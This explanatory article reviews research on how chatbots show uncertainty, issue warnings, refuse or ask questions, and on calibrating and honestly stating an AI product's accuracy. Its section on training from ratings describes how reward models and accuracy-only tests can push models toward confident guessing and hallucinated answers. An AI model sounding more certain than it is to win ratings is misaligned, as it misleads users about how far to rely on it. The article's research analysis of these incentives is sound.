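In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested "factuality indicators", displays meant to help people judge whether a chatbot's answer is true. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

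Before people learned whether an answer was right, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right ones 3.78, even though one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day. The choice of confidence indicator made little difference, and even that disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Some of the results depend on whether the display showed high or low confidence:

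| Average, on five-point scales | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, before people knew | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Change in trust after they knew | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Change in overall impression after they knew | −0.81 | −0.63 |

Trust fell further after a high-confidence display, and Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident mistake breaks an expectation the display created. They suggest that cautious displays may be better. But the extra fall was only 0.15 points, and people had also rated the high-confidence answers 0.15 points more accurate. If the high-confidence group's initial trust was higher by a similar amount, both groups ended up trusting the chatbot about equally. The low-confidence display would then have reduced disappointment only by making people think less of the chatbot from the start.

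Eight people aged 16 to 29 said in interviews that they expected to mind a wrong answer less if the AI had expressed low confidence in it. One said, "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect". Another said that after a confident mistake they would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. They were reacting to imagined situations, and people often keep using products they say they will give up.

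Interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence display means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment initially trusted percentages less than labels.

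### Marking the doubtful parts of a long answer

A general statement of uncertainty doesn't tell readers which sentence to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot answered four of the questions correctly. People could follow its links or search the web before answering.

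One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the chatbot's reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The last group saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the chatbot | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | Own answers right |
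|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step of the reasoning | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The shaded words, which gave the most detail about uncertainty, made people agree with the chatbot more often. That effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

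One possible reason is what the shading measures. A language model builds words from smaller pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. Villavicencio and colleagues scored a word's uncertainty as

u = 1 − exp(average of log p)

where p is the probability of each token in the word. For example, if a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 29%. This measures how predictable the word was. A harmless word can score high because the model could have used a synonym, and a false claim can score low because the model often repeats it. Readers may then take an unshaded sentence as one that they don't need to check.

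People did less checking when they saw the reasoning diagram, even though it made them less sure of their own answers. They followed a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also looked different and came from different calculations. Villavicencio and colleagues did this deliberately because each level of detail needs its own method. A better way of scoring words might have produced a different result.

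*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out doubtful details in a long answer and ranks them. For each detail, the tool explains how it might be wrong, for instance that a location may have been confused with another, and suggests a way to check it. Eighteen people used this tool on one text and a simpler version, which labelled sentences as having low, medium or high support, on another. They could check only five statements in each text.

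| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements that were not wrong, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

All the differences were significant except the last. With U-Lens, almost every check targeted a real error, but more than a quarter of the judgements were still wrong. Finding the doubtful statement was apparently easier than judging whether it was true.

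The tool's marks indicated the errors in these texts unusually well, and people began to depend on them. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A tool that missed more errors might therefore do harm, even if each of its warnings was justified. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. Both versions displayed some uncertainty, so the study can't show whether U-Lens is better than plain text.

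### Does a fuller warning help?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with fuller warnings in an experiment on health information. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. Some cards were about AI in general and others about health. The cards came in four versions, two of which also explained why language models have these problems, for example because they generate text from probabilities.

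Everyone then read the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards. Trust was lower with the cards on every subscale: belief in the AI's competence and good intentions, willingness to depend on it, willingness to share personal information, and willingness to follow its advice. Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect (p = 0.071).

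Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model for health questions. People learned that the AI could be wrong, but their confidence in making that decision was not significantly different with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97).

Confidence is a poor measure of good judgement, though. Without the cards, people who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them, and some of them should have become less sure. The experiment didn't test whether anyone made better choices, so the loss of trust could have made people appropriately careful or discouraged them from using helpful answers.

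People seem to have applied the warning selectively. It reduced their preference for AI over ordinary web search when they wanted medical questions answered or help with a condition such as arthritis. It made no significant difference for emotional companionship, where they preferred AI throughout. In further exploratory analyses, the cards were associated with higher decision confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among those who enjoy analytical thinking less.

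The study doesn't show whether the usual one-line disclaimer has any effect, because everyone in the comparison group saw it. That group also didn't use the cards, so part of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about AI's failures.

### When the chatbot declines to answer

A chatbot can refuse to answer instead of giving a doubtful answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was only about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Even when refusals were rare (2 of 18 questions), an explanation raised satisfaction only to 1.9. The published figures imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 with correct answers and 3.0 with invented ones.

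At the end, Nahar and colleagues also asked people how competent, trustworthy and useful the chatbot was overall. Although people disliked individual refusals, these ratings did not differ significantly between chatbots that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often.

People also rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that answered everything. They may have been right, because the researchers spread the refusals across questions regardless of whether the chatbot would have been wrong. Half of the answers people received were invented, however often the chatbot refused. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn a better reputation, but this experiment didn't test that.

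Reactions also depended on how strongly users needed definite answers, which Nahar and colleagues measured with items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People with a strong need rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and were worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. The users most likely to complain about a cautious chatbot may therefore be among those who benefit most from its caution.

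A chatbot that is unsure what the user wants can also ask a clarifying question. People like being asked, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

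People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They missed faults more often on topics the assistant had asked about. Some of their extra satisfaction was justified, because the recommendations fitted their stated preferences. But satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown that they were catching fewer faults.

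### Is candour worth a lower rating?

When a chatbot admits doubt, users find its answer less satisfying, a drawback that companies can see. Admitting doubt can also keep users from acting on a mistake or being disappointed, but companies may never see that benefit because users don't give high ratings for problems they avoided.

The evidence that a chatbot's expressions of doubt prevent wrong reliance is stronger than the evidence that they prevent disappointment. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people's answers more accurate, and in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, well-placed hedges made people much less likely to accept wrong messages. The evidence on disappointment consists of the smaller falls in trust that Warren and colleagues measured and their interviewees' predictions of how they would feel. Trust may have fallen less because it started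 lower. Someone who has used a chatbot for months and acted on several bad answers may value a warning much more than someone rating a screenshot, but no one in these experiments had that experience with the chatbot they were rating.

People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure, but they don't always reward it for saying so. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, and 42% said so even for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with answers that seemed more confident, but this doesn't show that confidence caused the satisfaction, since correct answers also seemed more confident than invented ones.

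### Does training on ratings reward overconfidence?

User preferences can affect a chatbot's behavior as well as its sales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people repeatedly choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

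The satisfaction ratings from Nahar and colleagues suggest how strong this pressure could be. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. With averages of 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for invented ones, the expected rating for answering is

3.8·p + 3.0·(1 − p) = 3.0 + 0.8·p

The average rating for answers never fell below 3.0, while even the best-liked refusals averaged only 1.9. A chatbot trained purely on such ratings would do best by answering every question, including those it was certain to get wrong. Training on people's ratings of the whole system might create much less pressure to answer, because those ratings did not fall when the chatbot refused.

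*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* is about a similar problem with the tests developers use. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns p points on average, so it always pays unless p is zero. If the test instead deducts k points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when

p − k·(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k)

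If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the test deducts three points, the model needs more than a 75% chance. Developers can change the penalty on a test, but they can't make users more annoyed by wrong answers, especially those that users don't notice are wrong.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people who compare answers for training often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and that models therefore learn to produce what looks like knowledge. This fits the ratings of refusals, but the argument is based on earlier work, not a new experiment. Those ratings may also overstate how much people dislike hedges, because a refusal, unlike a hedged answer, gives the user nothing to use.

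However, some preference data links hedging with higher ratings. Developers often use AI models instead of people to rate answers, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of these AI ratings for answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. For example, "appears to be" occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones.

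These ratings came from GPT-4V, an older model, and are not evidence of what people prefer. "The man appears to be smiling" is also a normal way to describe a photograph and hardly an admission of ignorance. The same work found that AI judges can reward hedged wording even when the answer's content about the image is unchanged. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to hedge right and wrong answers alike, which would give users little reason to take any particular hedge seriously.

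## How should a product set expectations and show uncertainty?

A company should tell users how often its product fails at the kinds of task they will give it. The product should show uncertainty about a single result only if its confidence scores are accurate and users can act on the information. Microsoft, Google and Apple all give designers similar advice. Much of it is professional judgement, and the parts researchers have tested mostly concern users' reliance on the product rather than their satisfaction with it.

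### What do Microsoft, Google and Apple advise?

One of Microsoft's 18 guidelines for AI products, *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, recommends helping users understand how often a system may make mistakes. One example of such mistakes is a fitness tracker missing steps on stairs and counting steps while its wearer sits on a swing. Microsoft warns that unrealistic expectations can disappoint people and make them abandon a product.

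*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research into 18 guidelines. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products. They found the guideline about mistakes relevant but often ignored. The exercise tested whether designers could understand and recognise the guidelines, but it didn't test whether following them made users more satisfied.

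Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023). For each guideline, people read about two fictional products, one that followed it and one that didn't. To test the guideline about mistakes, one product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 people who passed an attention check, 22 saw no difference between the products. Another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Li and colleagues discarded the results, so the guideline remained untested, but the responses suggest that users easily miss a one-word hedge.

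In their survey about a presentation coach, most people (55 of 64) preferred the product that listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, to one that promised only to improve their style. But 12 of them took the list to mean they would get more detailed feedback. A description meant to keep expectations realistic can therefore raise them.

Microsoft also advises matching the precision of numbers to the system's performance, for instance by using ranges or "about" when the system may be wrong. To support this, it cites research showing that inflated expectations cause frustration, including the game experiments by Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk. Those experiments, however, found effects in both directions.

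*Set the right expectations*, from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), advises designers to make a system's limits clear and to avoid suggesting that unreliable technology works perfectly when the stakes are high. PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* gives the example of a running app. Telling runners that the recommended routes don't take street lighting into account is better than warning them to "Be careful on your evening run," because they then know what to check.

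In its guidebook, Google PAIR argues that admitting a prediction could be wrong may reduce trust in it, but that people may use the product more in the long term because they are less likely to be disappointed. Single-session experiments can't confirm this because it concerns months of use. The guidebook draws on dozens of Google's user studies, but the company keeps the details private, so outsiders can't check them.

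Apple advises designers to check that confidence scores match the quality of results, and not to show confidence if they are unsure of the match. It then advises translating the scores into familiar concepts or, where possible, actions. "Consider waiting for a better price" is more useful to a traveller than a percentage. Apple recommends numbers mainly where people expect them, as in weather forecasts, sports statistics and polls.

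Agreement among guidelines is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers borrow from one another. Amershi and colleagues developed their guidelines partly from existing industry advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) also recommends communicating a system's limits, in a chapter that reviews all three companies' guidelines.

In the table below, "tested" means an experiment examined the rule or something very close to it, and "extrapolated" means the support comes from a related finding or argument.

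| Rule | Company | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how often the system makes mistakes | Microsoft | Tested for reliance, extrapolated for satisfaction | People followed weak lie-detection advice less often when they knew its accuracy |
| Match the precision of words and numbers to performance | Microsoft | Professional judgement | The "might like" test failed |
| State specific limits | Google | Tested, with mixed results | Warnings prevented harm with one pair of woodpeckers but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy |
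| Avoid implying perfection, so that users stay longer | Google | Extrapolated | Short experiments on high expectations conflict |
| Know what scores mean before showing them | Apple | Tested for decisions | People gained less from AI help with photographs when scores were too high or too low |
| Translate scores into familiar concepts or actions | Apple | Professional judgement | People misread percentages, but that doesn't show that suggested actions work better |
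| Hide results when confidence is low | Apple | Extrapolated | It follows from the costs of errors, if the scores are accurate |

### When is a suggestion worth showing?

Suppose an app scans household post and marks letters that need a reply by a deadline. If it marks a letter that has no deadline, the user wastes a minute reading it. If it misses a real deadline, the user may have to pay a late fee. Designers need to weigh these two errors when they decide how sure the app should be before it marks a letter.

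Let p be the probability that the letter has a deadline, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Marking the letter is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. Leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Marking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)·c_FP < p·c_FN

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed deadline is 10 times as bad as a wasted minute, the app should mark any letter with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of containing a deadline, even though many of those letters probably don't contain one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false positive is 10 times as bad as a miss, as might be true of an app that throws letters away, the threshold rises to 91%.

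Eric Horvitz's method for handling uncertainty predates current AI products. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, the method compares the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on an uncertain guess with those of waiting for the user.

Often the system can also ask the user. Suppose a smart home can turn on the heating, ask first or do nothing, and p is the probability that the user wants the heating on. Assign a penalty of 10 to turning it on when it isn't wanted, 5 to leaving it off when it is wanted, and 1 to asking. Doing nothing has the lowest expected penalty when 5p < 1, so when p is below 20%. Turning the heating on without asking has the lowest expected penalty when 10·(1 − p) < 1, so when p is above 90%. Between 20% and 90%, the system should ask.

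In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020), 20 people acted out daily routines in a mock living room while a researcher secretly controlled the appliances. Most said they wanted the system to act without asking when it was confident, but to ask first when it was unsure or the action was dangerous, such as turning on gas.

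The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but users who get too many may stop reading the alerts and miss real deadlines. The 9% threshold is therefore a starting point for testing.

### A procedure for one product

The companies' advice and the experiments suggest this procedure:

1. Measure what people expect before they use the product.
2. Measure accuracy separately for each type of task.
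3. Check the calibration of the confidence scores.
4. Choose what to state in advance and what to show with each output.
5. Choose a format.
6. Test satisfaction and appropriate reliance together.
7. Repeat the measurements after each model change.

The letter app shows how this might work, using invented figures.

The team first asks 200 potential customers what they expect. On average, the customers think the app will find 19 of every 20 letters with a deadline, and that 16 of every 20 letters it marks will have one. The team asks two questions to measure expectations about misses and false alarms separately.

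The team then collects 1,000 letters, has people record which ones have deadlines, and runs the app with a 9% threshold.

| Type of letter | Letters with a deadline | Found by the app | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed bills | 120 | 118 | 98% |
| Official letters | 77 | 66 | 86% |
| Handwritten letters | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 217 | 190 | 88% |

The app also marks 110 letters that have no deadline. It classifies 86% of all the letters correctly, but that figure would mislead users, because an app that never marked any letter would be correct for the 78% that have no deadline.

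### Are the scores calibrated?

To check calibration, the team sorts the letters into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that really had a deadline. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of letters in group b, N is the total number of letters, share_b is the proportion of letters in group b that have a deadline, and score_b is the group's average score. ECE is the average gap between score_b and share_b, weighted by group size.

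| Score | Letters | Average score | Share with a deadline | Gap, in points | Contribution to ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 600 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% to 9% | 100 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 9% to 50% | 100 | 30% | 36% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 80 | 70% | 65% | 5 | 0.4 |
| Above 90% | 120 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.2 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 3.0 |

The app's low ECE of 3 points comes mainly from 600 easy letters, which it correctly gives very low scores. The errors that matter to users are in the smaller groups. When the app is most confident, it is wrong 15% of the time instead of the 5% its scores imply. Letters scored between 5% and 9% fall below the threshold, although 15% of them have a deadline.

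Leaving those 100 letters unmarked costs 15 × 10 = 150, while marking them all would cost 85 × 1 = 85. The team therefore recalibrates the app by replacing each group's score with the share of its letters that had a deadline, which lifts this group above the threshold. The team needs to check the change on new letters, because 15 out of 100 is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 23%, so the true share could be almost exactly at the threshold.

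Suppose the new letters give the same results. The app now finds 205 of the 217 deadlines (94%), including 13 of the 20 in handwritten letters. It marks 400 letters, and about half of these have no deadline. The total penalty for its errors falls from 380 to 315.

ECE has other weaknesses. It depends on how the team chooses the groups, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. It also doesn't measure how well the scores separate letters with a deadline from those without one. If the app gave every letter a score of 21.7%, the overall share of letters with a deadline, its ECE on this sample would be zero.

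### Which accuracy figure should users see?

A figure of 94% describes a single letter, but users care about what happens over months. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. It tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

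The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right when given four tries at each of four variants. For the same five models, that rate averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If mistakes happened at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured figures are higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, where trying again doesn't help. One user may therefore see the same failure every day, while another with slightly different tasks never sees it.

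The choice of figure also changes how products compare. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Results on this stricter measure also vary by type of task. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but 70% on questions about what is in a picture.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so neither figure predicts how often a model will fail at ordinary work. But a product team can use the same method on its own tasks.

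Single-try accuracy is useful to someone who asks one question and can check the answer, but someone who automates a weekly job needs to know how often the whole series will succeed. For the letter app, the clearest figure may be the number of misses per year. A household that gets 60 letters a year with deadlines can expect the app to miss about three of them. If the misses were independent, about 3% of such households would have no misses in a year.

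### What should the app say, and when?

The team can now compare expectations with results. People expected the app to find 19 of every 20 deadlines, and it does. But they expected 16 of every 20 marked letters to have a deadline, and only about 10 do. False alarms are where users are most likely to be disappointed, so the welcome screen should mention them:

"This tool finds about 19 in 20 letters with a deadline, but it misses many handwritten ones. About half the letters it marks won't need a reply, because we'd rather you check extra letters than miss one that does."

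The text gives no number for handwritten letters because the team tested only 20 that had deadlines. Finding 13 of those 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Leaving the number out follows Microsoft's advice on precision, but a larger test would justify including one.

A product should show its overall rates on the welcome screen. It should show doubt about a particular letter beside that letter if the user can still do something about it. Several of Chiang and colleagues' participants saw no use for a confidence score once the system had acted and they could no longer intervene. Google PAIR similarly asks what a user should do differently when a system is 85.8% certain instead of 87%.

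Users' preferences don't clearly favor one format for showing confidence. Of Chiang and colleagues' 20 participants, nine preferred percentages, seven preferred categories such as "high confidence", and the other four liked both or gave no opinion. One person who saw "20% confidence" wondered whether it meant the system was 80% sure. Another thought any display of confidence made the product seem unfinished. Confident mistakes annoyed participants most, but some also counted a correct action as a failure if the system had shown little confidence in it.

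Google PAIR recommends making clear what users should do under each category. The letter app could use two:

| Label | Letters marked | Share with a deadline | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably has a deadline" | 200 | 77% | Confirm the date and add it to a calendar |
| "Worth a quick look" | 200 | 26% | Read the highlighted sentence |

The labels should differ in colour or position as well as wording, since many people overlooked the difference between "might" and "will". The app shouldn't label the remaining 600 letters "No deadline", because 12 of them have one and the label would discourage users from checking.

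### Testing satisfaction and reliance together

Google PAIR's sample questions for user research cover how much people trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with an explanation. A product could do well on both and still lead people into mistakes. The team therefore needs test letters whose right answers it knows, including some that the app gets wrong.

Suppose it randomly assigns 500 new users to the honest welcome screen or to a plain one that says only "Never miss a deadline". After four weeks, the users rate their satisfaction and then sort 30 test letters with the app's help.

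| Invented results | Plain welcome screen | Honest welcome screen |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 5.55 |
| Acted on correctly marked letters | 96% | 95% |
| Dismissed wrongly marked letters | 81% | 84% |
| Found deadlines that the app had missed | 22% | 41% |

The team had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.3 points in satisfaction. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 250 people per group give about an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss when there is no true difference. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.26 points to a gain of 0.16, so the honest screen passes. Its users also catch almost twice as many of the app's misses. A test that measured only satisfaction would have found no clear difference between the screens.

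The team should also count people who stop using the app during the four weeks, since the survey will miss them.

### What changes when the model changes?

Switching to a new model can make all the performance figures on a product's welcome screen wrong. On the stricter measure used by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Settings also affect scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 80.5% to 63% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering.

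A product team doesn't always choose when its model changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team that relied on the older model would have needed to repeat its tests even though it hadn't changed its own product.

An update can also improve the average while making one task worse. For example, a new model might find 206 of the 217 deadlines instead of 205, but only 10 of the 20 in handwritten letters instead of 13. With so few letters, the drop could be due to chance, so the team should test more handwritten letters before releasing the update. It should also repeat the calibration check, since the old corrections may not work for the new model's scores.

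Amershi and colleagues recommend limiting disruptive changes and telling users about new or updated capabilities. In the product-description surveys by Li and colleagues, 61 of 68 people preferred a product that announced such changes. But they chose between two descriptions side by side, so this doesn't show that users read update notices.

### Should a company understate what its product can do?

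If people enjoy being pleasantly surprised, a company could make them happier by promising less than it delivers. The best example is the travel agent that people rated more highly after reading that it was like a toddler. Time reports a similar finding by Ayelet Gneezy, that people are happier when something surpasses their expectations than when it merely meets them. On this view, understatement improves users' experience of the same product, with no apparent harm to anyone.

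However, a company may gain little by beating its stated accuracy if users treat that figure as a promise. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* reports that Gneezy and Nicholas Epley asked people how they felt about broken, kept and exceeded promises. On a scale from −5 to 5, happiness at the time was −3 for a broken promise, 4 for a kept one and 3 for an exceeded one.

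A small understatement might backfire. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014) found in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* that assimilation-contrast theory explained software users' responses, including satisfaction, better than five other models. If that theory holds here, only a large understatement would please users, which is also the most misleading kind.

Understating a product's accuracy may also stop people from ever trying it, and a satisfaction survey of users would miss them. The low ratings for the toddler description among people who hadn't used the agent suggest this can happen. Someone who often misses deadlines and turns down the letter app because it supposedly finds only half of them has lost something useful.

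Those who do use it may rely on it too little. Suppose the modest description makes users slightly happier but leads them to ignore 15% of the correctly marked letters. They would miss about 31 more deadlines for every 1,000 letters. At a cost of 10 each in late fees, that adds about 310 to the app's error cost of 315, almost doubling it.

Understating a product's accuracy is also deceptive. People use accuracy figures to decide whether to buy a product, which one to choose and how carefully to check its work. A company that deliberately understates the figure to improve its ratings interferes with those decisions, just as it would by exaggerating.

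A company can still be cautious without misleading anyone. The letter app found 205 of 217 deadlines, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 91% to 97%. The team can tell users that the app finds at least nine in ten deadlines and expect that to hold, but saying it finds about half would be a lie, even if users were delighted when it did better.
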